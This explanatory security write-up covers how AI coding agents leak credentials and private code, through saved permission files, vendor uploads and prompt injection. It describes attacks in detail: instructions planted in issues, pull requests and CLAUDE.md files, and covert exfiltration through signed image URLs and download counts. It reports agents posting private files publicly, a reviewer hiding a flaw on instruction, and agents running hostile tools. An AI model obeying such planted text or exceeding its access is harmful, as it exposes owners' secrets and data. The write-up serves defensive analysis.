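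Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on the forum Hacker News that Claude Code had historically not removed secrets from what it saves. He said the team was looking at ways to prevent the problem, including basic secret scanning. He recommended auto mode over permission rules, but agreed when a reader pointed out that the same exposure could occur in auto mode.

Cherny also argued that people must have created the exposed copies by hand and checked them in, because Claude Code excludes the file when it creates it. The evidence is against the claim that people created the copies by hand. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that GitGuardian reviewed about 3,000 occurrences and found every secret in a rule with the exact form that the permission prompt writes. The claim that people checked the copies in is also doubtful,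 because Claude co-authored a commit that changed the file in 539 of the 1,105 repositories with a secret in the current file.

Users had been reporting the problem since August 2025. Lakera's *your ai coding assistant just shipped your api keys* describes the same file appearing in npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. iTnews reports that Lakera found credentials in 33 copies of the file across 30 packages in April 2026.

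Apiiro and Hush, which both sell security products, looked only at public repositories and didn't test whether the credentials worked. One organisation that Apiiro contacted confirmed that its key was live. GitGuardian's separate count gives a better idea of how many work. GitGuardian searched everything pushed to public GitHub from January 2025 to 7 November 2026, including files since deleted, and found 31,088 distinct credentials in these settings files. Of those, 5,343 (17%) worked when detected. Monthly leaks peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and fell to 959 in October. Auto mode became the default in August, which could explain some of the fall, since fewer prompts should mean fewer saved commands, but GitGuardian says it doesn't know what changed.

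These shares don't carry over directly to private code. Companies may have stricter rules than hobbyists, but GitGuardian's earlier figures suggest that people are less careful with passwords in private repositories. Credentials are exposed in the same way in public and private repositories. At the payments company, a committed settings file would give the processor's key to every colleague who clones the repository and every cloud agent that works on it. Malware can also read a file that nobody commits. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm packages and ran TruffleHog on its victims' machines to find their credentials.

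Apiiro advises replacing every credential that Claude Code's "Don't ask again" file has ever held before cleaning up, because deleting the file leaves old versions in the history and in other people's clones. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* suggests a server rule that rejects the file by name. The rule checks only newly added files, so passwords can still accumulate in a copy that Git already tracks. GitGuardian also found 613 secrets from these files in public container images, and one token appeared in 559 versions of a single image.

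### What the vendor receives and keeps

The model usually runs on a vendor's servers, so whatever the agent reads leaves the company. If the payments agent opens the settings file, the harness sends the payment processor's key to the vendor with the next request and with later ones, until it shortens the conversation.

Some harnesses have sent more than the agent read. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* describes what a researcher known as Cerblab found when examining Grok Build, xAI's coding agent. When the agent read a .env file, the program sent the contents to xAI unredacted, once in the request to the model and again in an archive of the session. Separately, the program uploaded every tracked file and the Git history, whether or not the agent had opened them. Telling the agent to leave certain files alone would not have stopped this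 separate upload, because the program ran it without involving the model.

What happens to the data afterwards depends on the vendor's terms. For its cloud agents, Cursor says that in Privacy Mode it never trains on customers' code and keeps the code only to run the agent. With the mode off, it collects prompts and development environments to improve the product. The setting in force when an agent starts generally matters most. If a user turns Privacy Mode on while an agent is running, that agent continues with it off until it finishes.

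Privacy Mode doesn't mean that Cursor stores nothing. An older version of the mode did block cloud storage, and cloud agents don't work with it, because they have to store code while they run. Each run leaves two kinds of data behind:

- The conversation history contains the prompts, the model's replies, the tool calls and any demonstration files the agent made. Cursor keeps it indefinitely by default.
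- Environment snapshots are encrypted copies of the virtual machine's disk, which let an agent resume without cloning the repository again. Cursor deletes a snapshot once nobody has used it for 90 days.

The 90 days start again each time an agent starts or resumes from the snapshot. If the refund agent finishes on 1 September, its snapshot will expire on 30 November. If a colleague resumes the agent on 15 November, the expiry date moves to 13 February.

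Customers can delete a conversation through Cursor's API, and an administrator on the Enterprise plan can have all the team's conversations deleted after 90 days. Neither option affects the snapshots, which nobody can delete on demand. If a merchant's customer asks the payments company to erase their records, the company can remove them from the old transactions in the test data and rewrite the repository's history the same day, but a copy would stay on the snapshot's disk for up to three more months. If the agent had printed the file, a copy would also stay in the conversation history.

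Cursor hides the values of runtime secrets in transcripts, but the processor's key is in a file that nobody registered as a secret. If the agent displays that file, the key probably goes into a conversation that Cursor keeps until someone deletes it. The company can limit the damage by replacing the key after the run, though it can't do the same for customers' names.

### ZCode and the missing consent

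Terms are useful only if the software complies with them, and in one reported case it apparently did not. *Inside ZCode* (ferstar, 2026), a developer's pseudonymous blog post of 18 September 2026, reports that ZCode, the desktop coding agent of the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), had made a 313 MB encrypted file from a commercial project. A status file beside it recorded 564 failed attempts to upload it.

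ferstar took the program apart and reconstructed the process. ZCode asks Z.ai's server for permission to upload, and the server sends back a public encryption key. ZCode then compresses the working folder, leaving out some material such as installed libraries, and encrypts the archive with a fresh key. It encrypts that key in turn with the server's public key, and sends the package straight to storage at Alibaba Cloud. Only the matching private key can open the package, and Z.ai alone holds it. The developer whose code is inside can't.

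ZCode left a readable list of the 42,411 files in one snapshot. The .git directory made up 86.6% of the data by size, and the current source and documents about 13.4%, according to DoNews' *智谱ZCode上传全量代码库，是否合规？* (2026). Besides code, a .git directory can hold passwords deleted long ago, the names of internal servers and unpublished branches, and traces of work that a developer deliberately undid.

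In ferstar's analysis, neither of two seemingly relevant switches in the program stopped the uploads. One controlled whether Z.ai could train on the data, and the other controlled whether its server indexed snapshots that had already arrived. Being logged in was enough to start the process, and one session could produce up to 62 captures. When ferstar deleted the waiting package, ZCode made another within half an hour. DoNews found that the privacy policy covered text, files and code that users submit in conversation, but did not mention whole repositories or their history.

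It is less certain how much data reached Z.ai. Tom's Hardware's *Devs say Chinese AI company silently uploaded hundreds of megabytes* reports that ferstar's large archive never arrived but a 15 KB file did, and mentions a second blogger with a similar experience. Chengming Technology announced that ZCode had uploaded six of the company's workspaces, including database passwords and employees' personal information. Three days later it withdrew the statement, saying that it had "wrong evidence" (The Indian Express' *China’s Z.ai disables AI coding assistant features after security issue*).

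Z.ai apologised on the day of the post and confirmed part of it. It said that a feature that generates a project wiki could upload repository data and had been on by default. It said it destroyed the data after making the wiki pages. ferstar had argued that a key only the server can use has one purpose, to let the server read the code. But a wiki built in the cloud would need such a key too, so the encryption alone doesn't show bad intent. The wiki is a weaker explanation for uploading the Git history, because Z.ai now states in its documentation that the feature doesn't read Git files, while the file list shows that the snapshot consisted mostly of them.

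Z.ai has since published ZCode's source code, and version 3.14.0 removed both the wiki feature and the upload paths. Z.ai says it didn't train models on the data. A Chinese government research institute found the storage area empty, and the security firm NSFOCUS confirmed its deletion. As of 24 September, Z.ai had not released the full reports or disclosed whether anyone had opened or decrypted the snapshots before the deletion (TechNode's *Zhipu says ZCode removed repository-upload paths after data controversy* (2026)).

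## Instructions from outsiders that reach private code

The leaks described so far needed no attacker, but someone who wants a company's code or keys can also write instructions where the company's agent will read them, and have the agent use its own access to fetch the code or keys.

### How a stranger's text becomes a request

Anyone with a GitHub account can usually open an issue on a public repository, comment on one or propose a change through a pull request. If a developer asks an agent to go through the open issues, the agent fetches their text with a tool. In an automated workflow, the harness often pastes the title and description into the prompt before the model starts. A pull request also includes files, which enter the agent's working folder when the job checks out the proposed change.

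The model may receive text that a person looking at the same page doesn't see. GitHub lets authors hide comments inside a description. Browsers don't display them, but the model receives them in the raw text. Microsoft (2026) found a prompt injection hidden this way when it looked at public repositories with AI workflows.

The outsider needs no access to private code because the agent already has it. Jha and colleagues separate the information that shapes an agent's decisions from its operational authority, meaning the actions it may perform. In these attacks, the outsider supplies some of the information to an agent whose authority comes entirely from the company. Ordinary access control does not block these attacks because the agent has a valid token and permission both to read the repository and to post a comment.

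Suppose the payments company also publishes a small library that merchants use to connect to its service. The library's repository is public, and an agent answers issues there using the token that opens all 40 private repositories. A stranger who can't open the refund code can ask about it in an issue, and the agent can look it up and reply.

### GitLost

Sasi Levi, research lead at the security company Noma, demonstrated almost exactly this on 6 July 2026 against GitHub Agentic Workflows, which keeps credentials out of the agent's container and holds the output until the agent has stopped.

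In *GitLost*, Levi describes a workflow that started whenever someone assigned an issue. It read the issue's title and description and posted a comment in reply. It could also read the owner's other repositories, including private ones. One issue, in a public repository, looked like a note from a sales executive after a customer meeting. Its routine requests included questions about the README files, which introduce a project, in that repository and in a private one. The agent fetched both files and posted their contents in a public comment.

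According to Levi, an attacker would only have to open an issue and wait, but something must then assign the issue. Levi says an automation did this, while mcp.directory's *GitLost*, which draws on the public test repository, reports that the researchers did. Levi also found that the attack worked with other triggers. The private README contained only a title and a few words, but the agent could have posted anything its token could read.

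The configuration was fairly cautious. mcp.directory found these safeguards in it or in GitHub's design:

- The token for GitHub was read-only. This kept the agent from changing the private repository, but copying a file only requires reading it.
- The gateway kept the token from the agent, but the agent could still ask it to fetch whatever the token opened.
- A guard on the GitHub MCP server can limit which repositories the agent reads and filter out text from untrusted authors. In this run it let through both the issue and the private file.
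- A firewall restricted network traffic. The data left through GitHub itself, which the workflow had to be able to reach.
- The output rules allowed only a single comment, but they put no limit on its content.
- A threat-detection job scanned the proposed output for anything suspicious, and the comment still went out.

GitHub's guardrails stopped some versions of the request, but Levi kept trying variations until one ordinary linking word made the question about the private file seem to continue the existing task. Accounts differ on which guardrail this defeated. mcp.directory suggests it was the threat-detection job. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes the earlier refusals to the model. That fits better with Levi's description of a model that reframed its answer when it should have refused.

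#### A design flaw or a bad configuration

Several developers objected, on the test issue itself and on Hacker News, that the researchers had created the weakness. The workflow's declared permissions covered only the repository it ran in, but the researchers had separately set up a personal access token with a wider scope and given it to the agent, which let it reach the private repository. GitHub already advises users in its documentation to limit a workflow to the repositories it needs. One commenter compared the setup to giving an ordinary pipeline job access to secrets and then running it on strangers' pull requests.

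Levi blames the system's design, which doesn't keep a strict boundary between the operator's instructions and untrusted text. mcp.directory answers the objection about the token by saying that a demonstration always has to set up the conditions it demonstrates, and that what matters is how many companies give a similarly broad token to an agent that reacts to public issues. It guesses that more companies do this than have checked, but gives no count.

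The objectors are right that a narrow token would have stopped GitLost, whatever the model did. But GitHub designed Agentic Workflows to contain a misbehaving agent, and such a system should limit the damage when a customer grants too much access. In this test, nothing compared the text's source with its destination.

It's also unclear what a better filter would have looked for. A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* pointed out that programmers solved SQL injection, an older attack on databases, by separating commands from user input. Here the user's input was meant to be a request, because the workflow existed to answer issues. The question about the private README was a normal one from somebody who wasn't entitled to the answer.

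Levi told GitHub about the attack before publishing. Noma proposed adding a warning to the documentation about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not added it, according to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*. GitHub also didn't respond to questions from The Register, a technology news site. When mcp.directory wrote its account, GitHub had released neither a code fix nor a public statement, and the flaw had no CVE number, the identifier that security tools use to track known flaws.

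### Crossing repositories and getting data out

More than a year before GitLost, the same kind of leak occurred in a session started by a user. In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), two researchers connected Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop app, to GitHub's official MCP server. Their demonstration account had a public repository and several private ones. They planted an instruction in a public issue, then asked the model, Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. It read the planted text, collected information from the private repositories and put it in a pull request on the public one. The leaked details included the names of private projects and the account owner's salary and plans to move abroad.

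A person could have intervened in this attack, unlike in GitLost, because Claude Desktop by default requires the user's approval before each tool call. However, Invariant Labs observed that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. The server's code had no bug, so GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server alone.

Invariant Labs recommended limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule its own product can enforce. The rule would have stopped GitLost too, because that agent read from two repositories in one run. It would offer less protection in the refund fix, where the card processor's key is in the repository the agent has to work on. It would also hinder any job that needs code from two repositories.

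In both cases the stolen text ended up on a public page. CamoLeak, which Omer Mayraz of Legit Security found in June 2025, sent stolen text out almost invisibly. It targeted GitHub Copilot Chat, which answers questions about code on GitHub's website. The assistant had no shell and ran no commands, but it could read whatever the person asking could read. Mayraz hid an instruction in the description of a pull request. When another user asked Copilot about that pull request, the instruction entered the conversation and Copilot followed it with that user's permissions.

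Getting the data out was harder because GitHub blocks the easiest method, which is to have Copilot's reply include an image whose web address contains the stolen text. Browsers on GitHub's site load images only from GitHub's own domains, and images from elsewhere have to pass through a GitHub proxy called Camo, which accepts only addresses that GitHub has signed. An attacker can't sign a new address during a conversation, but Legit Security's *CamoLeak* explains that Mayraz could obtain signed addresses in advance, one for each character, and have Copilot arrange them in the right order. The sequence of requests for tiny transparent images then spelled out the text.

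In Legit Security's tests, this attack retrieved the description of an undisclosed vulnerability from a private project. Mayraz also had Copilot search a codebase for Amazon keys and send out what it found. GitHub fixed the flaw on 14 August 2025 by turning off all images in Copilot Chat. A list of allowed domains would not have stopped the attack, because all the traffic went to an address that GitHub runs.

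A rule that a Hacker News commenter suggested in the discussion of GitLost, that an agent should never have permissions the user lacks, would not have prevented CamoLeak either. The rule would stop a stranger from using the payments agent to read the refund code, because the agent would have only the rights of whoever opened the issue. But in CamoLeak, Copilot Chat already worked with the rights of the person asking, and the attacker was someone else whose text was on the page. To cover this case, the agent would have to be limited to the rights of the least trusted author of anything it reads. An agent that opened a merchant's complaint would then lose access to the code it was supposed to fix.

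### Secrets in the pipeline

In a build pipeline the most valuable things within reach are often credentials. In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, published an attack called Comment and Control. The name is a pun on "command and control", the channel through which attackers direct a hacked machine. Here the channel is GitHub. The instruction arrives as ordinary GitHub text and the stolen secret leaves the same way, so the attacker doesn't need a server. VPN Central's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot* lists the route through each product:

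| Product | Where the instruction entered | Where the secret came out | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Pull request title | Pull request comment | Anthropic key and GitHub token |
| Gemini CLI Action | Issue text and comments | Issue comment | Gemini key |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Issue description, including hidden text | Commit | GitHub token, Copilot tokens and others |

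Whether a stranger can reach these secrets depends on what starts the job. Khan explains in *Copilot or Coconspirator* that GitHub runs some workflows in the context of the main repository and others in the context of a fork. The first kind can use the repository's secrets. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from jobs triggered by a pull request from a fork (OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*). But an agent needs a key to call its model, so a team that wants one to review every outside contribution has a reason to run it in the main repository's context.

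Anthropic, Google and GitHub did not publish security advisories or assign CVE numbers for the problems Guan reported, so a company running an old version of one of these workflows had no official warning that it needed to update. According to VibeCodeHQ, Anthropic received its report in October 2025 and paid a reward in November, and Google resolved the Gemini problem over the same two months. GitHub dismissed the Copilot report in February 2026, then reopened it and paid in March.

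#### When the harness makes the mistake

Comment and Control mostly depends on what the model can be persuaded to do with the tools it has. Elad Meged of Novee Security looked for mistakes in the harness as well, and presented the results at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* reports that Novee found the flaws in the vendors' own repositories, running default configurations. Each attack began with an issue that anyone could have written. (The Google flaw, in Gemini CLI, comes up again with the files that can make an agent run code.)

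Nobody is present to approve commands in a pipeline, so Claude Code's GitHub action has to approve some in advance. Meged got past its protections three times, according to notes on the talk by Arent:

1. The harness ran 23 checks on the text of a command, looking for signs of a second command hidden inside it. Meged found an approved Git command with an option that makes Git start another program. The text looked harmless, so it passed, and every secret in the workflow was exposed. Anthropic responded by removing most shell commands.
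2. Claude Code kept a list of more than 40 commands that it considered read-only and ran without asking. A shorter list confined some of them to the working folder. A command on the first list but missing from the second could read any file on the machine, including one that held the secrets. A reporting feature then published the result in the job's summary. Anthropic at first placed the unrestricted reading outside its threat model, then closed the route through the summary.
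3. The reading still worked, so Meged needed another way out. Claude Code's web tool could contact about 98 sites without permission, mostly so that it could look up documentation. One of these sites lets anyone publish files and shows how often people download them. By choosing which files to request, the agent could spell out a secret in the public download counts.

Anthropic fixed the problems one by one over about three months. The last method of extracting data resembles CamoLeak's. In both, the attacker works out the secret from which harmless requests are sent, and no single request contains anything that a filter would recognise.

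In the Codex case, OpenAI used two agents to sort incoming issues. The first read the stranger's text and was supposed only to classify it. A fixed program checked the classification, and the second agent, which had a GitHub token, then applied a label. Both agents worked in the same folder, so the first could leave a file of instructions there, and the second would load it as though the project's owners had written it. The program checked only the classification, which was valid, so it did not catch the file. OpenAI then split the workflow into two jobs with separate copies of the code, made the sandbox read-only and protected the instruction file from changes.

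Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, describes the flaws as failures in handing over trust, in which one part of the program labels something safe and another part, with more authority, acts on that label. A model that never followed a stranger's instructions would have stopped all of these attacks at the start. If the model sometimes follows them, a company depends on the vendor's lists and checks, most of which it has never seen.

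### GitInject: attacks on live pipelines

Individual demonstrations show that an attack can work, but researchers choose the setup and publish the successes. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) ran a fixed set of attacks against several products and also reported the failures. For each run, their program creates a new GitHub repository, installs a real workflow, submits the attack as an outsider would, checks the result through GitHub's API, and then deletes the repository. For attacks on the agent's judgement, a language model scored the reviews and the researchers checked each verdict they reported.

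The researchers tested eleven attacks on five workflows built on Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cline, an open-source coding agent. An outside contribution started the agent without anyone approving the run. The researchers mostly used the vendors' published configurations, but switched Gemini's trigger to the privileged kind so that secrets would be available. They ran each attack five times, and on GitHub all five runs always gave the same result.

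Every product was vulnerable to at least one serious attack, and one of these attacks directly involved private repositories. The Cline workflow responded to anyone who mentioned it in a comment. An issue that looked like a routine diagnostic request got it to list the owner's private repositories where anyone reading the issue could see them. The workflow used GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model.

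Whether a model complied with an instruction depended more on how the instruction arrived than on its wording. Six of the nine models in the main comparison refused every attempt to steal data or sway a review through the text of an issue or pull request. But seven of the nine, including four of those six, complied when the instruction came in a configuration file, such as CLAUDE.md, which holds a project's instructions for Claude. The outsider adds such a file to the pull request. When the job checks out the proposed change, the harness loads the file as the project's own guidance before the review begins.

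Isbarov and colleagues compared the two routes by sending the same instruction both ways to the seven models that had complied. In ten of 14 comparisons, the instruction worked when it was in the file but not when it was in the description. They also tested ten rewordings of each of two attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all the file versions succeeded while all the description versions failed. So training has made models more resistant to strangers' text, at least when the harness presents it as such. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 also resisted the instructions in files, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the test, did not.

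Some of the attacks stole credentials. The step that checks out the code normally leaves the job's GitHub token in the repository's Git settings on disk, where an agent that can read files can find it. In one of the attacks that stole nothing, the pull request added a security module with a subtle weakness and a configuration file with instructions for the reviewer, Claude, to leave that kind of problem to another team. Claude followed the instructions and didn't mention the weakness, though it had flagged it when the file was absent.

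Five runs per attack are too few to establish a success rate. If an attack fails all five times, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate is z²/(n + z²) = 3.84/8.84, or about 43%. The vendors have also had time to change their products since Isbarov and colleagues reported the attacks. When the team repeated two of the Claude attacks on GitLab and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, the attack through configuration files worked every time on both. The agent on Hugging Face also revealed its token every time the request came in a pull request's description, which never happened on GitLab or the original platform.

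#### What simulated tests missed

Most tests of prompt injection simulate the agent's tools instead of running them. Isbarov and colleagues ported their attacks to three such tests and compared the tests' predictions with live results for 69 combinations of attack, model and task. Fourteen of the combinations succeeded on GitHub. AgentDojo, the best of the three tests, missed ten of those 14 and wrongly predicted success for eight of the other 55. InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all 14. A simulated command line has no stored token, so an agent that obeys the attacker appears to find nothing.

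Live runs can also rule attacks out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested an attack that would have moved a project's release label to unreviewed code. It worked all five times from the owner's account, but the workflow never started from an outsider's fork because GitHub omits a piece of information that the workflow checks for.

#### What the defences cost

The researchers then tried defences against the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests, and measured utility on five legitimate review tasks.

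| Defence | Legitimate tasks completed (of 5) | Attacks that still succeed (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Don't leave the GitHub token on disk | 5 | 6 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 | 5 |
| Remove Markdown files before the review | 4 | 3 |
| The three measures above together | 4 | 2 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 4 | 0 |
| All of the above | 3 | 0 |

Keeping the token off the disk takes one line of configuration and had no downside in these tests, so there is little reason not to do it. Removing Markdown files, such as CLAUDE.md, removes most of the remaining risk. But Gemini CLI also accepts commands defined in another format, and a filter written for today's file types could miss new ones. All nine attacks still worked when the agent could only give advice and not merge anything itself, because they could still make its review misleading.

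The perfect score for trusted authors is unsurprising, because all nine attacks come from outsiders and the rule ignores outsiders. It also denies them the automated review that the workflow was meant to provide. That would matter little in the payments company's private repository, where only staff can propose changes. But the rule checks who submitted the text, so it would not block the merchant's complaint, which arrives under the name of a trusted colleague in customer support.

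### Attempts and confirmed thefts

Almost all the stolen data in these cases belonged to the researchers. Noma used its own repositories for GitLost, and Isbarov and colleagues attacked only repositories they had created. Novee tested the vendors' repositories, but did so to report the flaws. Lists of incidents can obscure the fact that these were researchers' tests. OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) classifies CamoLeak as an AI incident, partly because of "potential harm to users".

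*GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) says there were no confirmed reports of GitLost being used in a real attack as of 7 September 2026. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* says no widespread exploitation of the Novee flaws had been confirmed when they became public.

Microsoft began its own research after seeing prompt injection attempts in public repositories that used AI workflows from several vendors, though such attempts may achieve nothing. The best evidence of actual damage concerns Cline. On 17 February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of its command-line tool on npm. Isbarov and colleagues cite Cline's own account as a case where prompt injection in a workflow led to credential theft. The damage was a tampered release rather than a leak of private source code.

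A lack of reported thefts is more reassuring for attacks that leave easily noticed evidence. GitLost and the GitHub MCP attack leave the stolen text on a public page, where the owner or anyone else could notice it. CamoLeak left only requests for invisible images, and the last of the Claude Code attacks left a few extra downloads on another company's site. To catch the GitLost pattern early, mcp.directory suggests an alert whenever an agent's job reads a repository other than the one that triggered the job.

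## Repository files that steer the agent or run code

In the GitInject tests, instructions that models ignored in a pull request's description often worked when placed in a configuration file. Harnesses automatically load several kinds of file from a repository. Some contain text for the model to read, while others contain settings or commands that the harness applies or runs. A harmful file of the second kind can do damage without involving the model.

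### Advice for the model and commands for the harness

Teams keep instructions for agents in the repository so they don't have to repeat them in every request. Many agents look for a file named AGENTS.md. Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md and, since version 2.1.277, reads AGENTS.md if there is no CLAUDE.md. At the payments company, the file might tell the agent to run the refund tests before committing. Anthropic calls such instructions "context, not enforced configuration", because the model can fail to follow them.

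A hook is a command that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as the start of a session or just before a tool call. The model doesn't decide whether it runs. A company could use a hook to format code after every edit or to block a dangerous command. In Claude Code, hooks receive the same environment variables as the harness (Anthropic), so a malicious hook could read any key stored in those variables.

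| File in the repository | Contents | What the harness does with it |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md | Standing instructions | Adds the text to the model's input |
| Claude Code rules | Instructions, sometimes for certain files only | Adds the text when it applies |
| Skills | Instructions for a particular kind of task | Adds the text when the user or the model calls for it |
| Codex rules | Limits on commands, such as no commits outside the sandbox | Enforces them |
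| Permission settings | Actions to allow, deny or ask about | Enforces them |
| MCP configuration | A list of MCP servers | Starts them or connects to them |
| Hooks | Commands | Runs them |
| Environment files, such as .env | Named values | Loads them as environment variables |

"Rules" are advice in one product and are enforced in another, so a team that switches products could easily mistake one kind for the other. Environment files contain only values, but the wrong value can change what a program runs, because many programs take settings from environment variables.

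These files don't have to be in the top folder. When it starts, Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md from the working folder and every folder above it. It loads a CLAUDE.md from a subfolder once Claude opens a file there. A CLAUDE.md can also import other files. If an imported file is outside the working folder, Claude Code asks the user for approval first, to protect against files that other people commit to a shared project.

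### The Gemini CLI flaw

A flaw Google disclosed in April 2026 shows that loading a configuration file can be enough for an attack. It affected Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, when it ran in headless mode (without a user present).

According to OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), which reproduces Google's advisory, earlier versions of Gemini CLI automatically trusted the current folder in headless mode and loaded its configuration and environment variables. Gemini CLI looks for a project's configuration in a folder named .gemini. If a pipeline job copies the files from each pull request onto the runner and then has one of those versions review them, the author of the pull request controls the configuration and environment variables it loads.

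Gemini CLI also read these files before its sandbox started. MITRE's official record of the flaw, *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), places the error in the code that launches the sandbox's container. That code didn't properly neutralise input before using it in a system command, so a malicious environment file could run commands on the runner, outside the container meant to confine the agent.

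Kovacs reports in *Critical Gemini CLI Flaw Enabled Host Code Execution, Supply Chain Attacks* that the attack involved no prompt injection and no decision by the model. A more careful model would therefore not have prevented it. Novee, whose researcher Meged was among those who reported the flaw, said an outsider could access any secrets, credentials and source code that the workflow could access.

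Since version 0.39.1, Gemini CLI in headless mode requires someone to mark a folder as trusted before it loads the folder's configuration. This broke pipelines that relied on automatic trust, and Google told users to review every affected workflow. If a workflow handles only trusted input, such as pull requests from known colleagues, users can set a variable that trusts the folder. If it handles untrusted input, they should follow Google's hardening guidance before setting the variable. A hurried team could skip the hardening and set the variable to get its pipeline working again, which would restore the automatic trust that Google removed.

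The update also fixed a second flaw, which did require prompt injection. Gemini CLI has a mode called "yolo" that approves tool calls automatically. In this mode it ignored the details of a user's list of allowed commands, so a list meant to permit only one harmless shell command permitted every shell command. Gemini CLI now enforces the list in that mode too.

Google rated the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity. The advisory came out on 24 April, but Google didn't publish the CVE record, CVE-2026-12537, until 24 June. A company that tracks flaws only by CVE number would have learned of it two months late. Google's GitHub action normally runs the latest version of Gemini CLI, but a company that had set a specific version in its workflow had to upgrade by hand. When the record appeared, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation.

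### What project trust controls

The setting that Google extended to headless runs is an example of project trust, also called folder or workspace trust. The harness asks the user whether to trust a project and ignores the files that could run code until the user agrees.

According to Google's *Trusted Folders*, Gemini CLI scans the folder and lists the custom commands, MCP servers, hooks, skills and changed settings it finds. It also warns about risky settings, such as one that turns off the sandbox. The user can then trust the folder, trust its parent folder and everything in it, or refuse. If the user refuses, Gemini CLI ignores the project's settings and environment files, doesn't connect to MCP servers, and requires the user's approval before every tool call.

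Other products draw the line in slightly different places:

- Codex ignores the configuration, hooks and rules in an untrusted project's .codex folder. Even in a trusted project, it doesn't let the repository redirect credentials or choose which server receives the model requests (OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*).
- Claude Code holds back a project's rules for allowing actions without a prompt, but applies its rules for denying actions or asking about them right away (Anthropic). Those rules can only make the agent more cautious.
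- Zed, a code editor, also holds back language servers, the programs that analyse code as someone edits it, because installing and starting one runs code.

Project trust mostly covers configuration, not text. OpenAI's list of what Codex ignores in an untrusted project doesn't include AGENTS.md. A README isn't configuration in any of these products, and an agent may need to read it to do its job.

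Trust also tends to persist after a repository's files change. Gemini CLI asks once per folder whether to trust it and saves the answer. If a developer trusts the payments repository in January and a colleague adds a hook in March, the January answer still applies. Claude Code asks separately about new MCP servers, which covers one kind of later change.

In a pipeline, nobody is there to answer whether to trust the folder. Claude Code skips the question in unattended runs. Gemini CLI stops with an error if its folder trust feature is on and the folder isn't trusted, unless the workflow overrides the check. Google's documentation says the feature is off by default, but the advisory describes ordinary interactive sessions as already requiring trust, so a company should check the setting on its own machines.

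Before version 2.1.53, Claude Code had a flaw in the order it loaded its configuration that let a repository's settings file get past the trust question, according to CraftedSignal, a feed of security threats. Until version 2.1.257, a settings file in the repository could also switch on the mode that bypasses permission prompts. Claude Code now accepts that setting only from the user or the organisation. Administrators can also block all hooks except those the organisation has deployed.

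When a Claude Code cloud session works on a single repository, it normally reads the settings committed there because they are part of the clone. It doesn't read the developer's personal settings, which stay on the laptop, so a personal rule that stops Claude from opening .env files has no effect in the cloud.

### Friendly Fire: hostile code in a security check

Project trust gives no protection when ordinary documentation alone can mislead the agent. The AI Now Institute, which studies AI policy, demonstrated this in a 2026 brief on an attack called Friendly Fire. In the demonstration, the agent was checking an outside library for security problems, a task that both Anthropic and OpenAI promote.

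The researchers copied geopy, an open-source Python library for looking up locations, and added a few files, including a hostile program disguised as a code checker. Nothing in the library used the program, but the researchers added a short note to the README recommending a security check that would start it. They then asked the agent to perform security testing on the folder. The agent found the note, examined the program, judged it safe and ran it without asking the user.

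The attack worked on both products that the researchers tested:

| | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | 2.1.116, 2.1.196, 2.1.198 and 2.1.199 | 0.142.4 |
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
| Approval | Auto mode | Auto-review |

Auto-review is Codex's counterpart to auto mode and handles requests to, for example, run a command outside the sandbox. The researchers added no hooks, plugins or MCP servers to either product. They designed the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked on the other models without changes.

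Sonnet 5 sometimes recognised that the added files didn't belong to the real geopy, and Opus 4.8 sometimes saw that the program didn't match its supposed source code, but both ran the program anyway. When asked directly whether the code contained any prompt injection, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 found none.

The attack probably worked because running a security tool is a normal part of a security check. AI Now compares it with a cruder attempt, in which the maintainer of jqwik, a testing tool for Java, added text telling agents to delete all jqwik tests and code. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but some other agents didn't.

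The same difference may explain why auto mode failed here after resisting every attempt in the test Anthropic commissioned. Friendly Fire closely resembles the attack Willison doubted a classifier would catch.

The user didn't have to accept a trust question for the attack to work. Versions that used CLAUDE.md or its Codex equivalent also succeeded.

According to AI Now, the attack falls outside the security disclosure policies of both Anthropic and OpenAI. The researchers told both companies about it anyway and offered to help reproduce it, but the brief doesn't mention a reply. They published a version of the attack with a harmless program in place of the hostile one.

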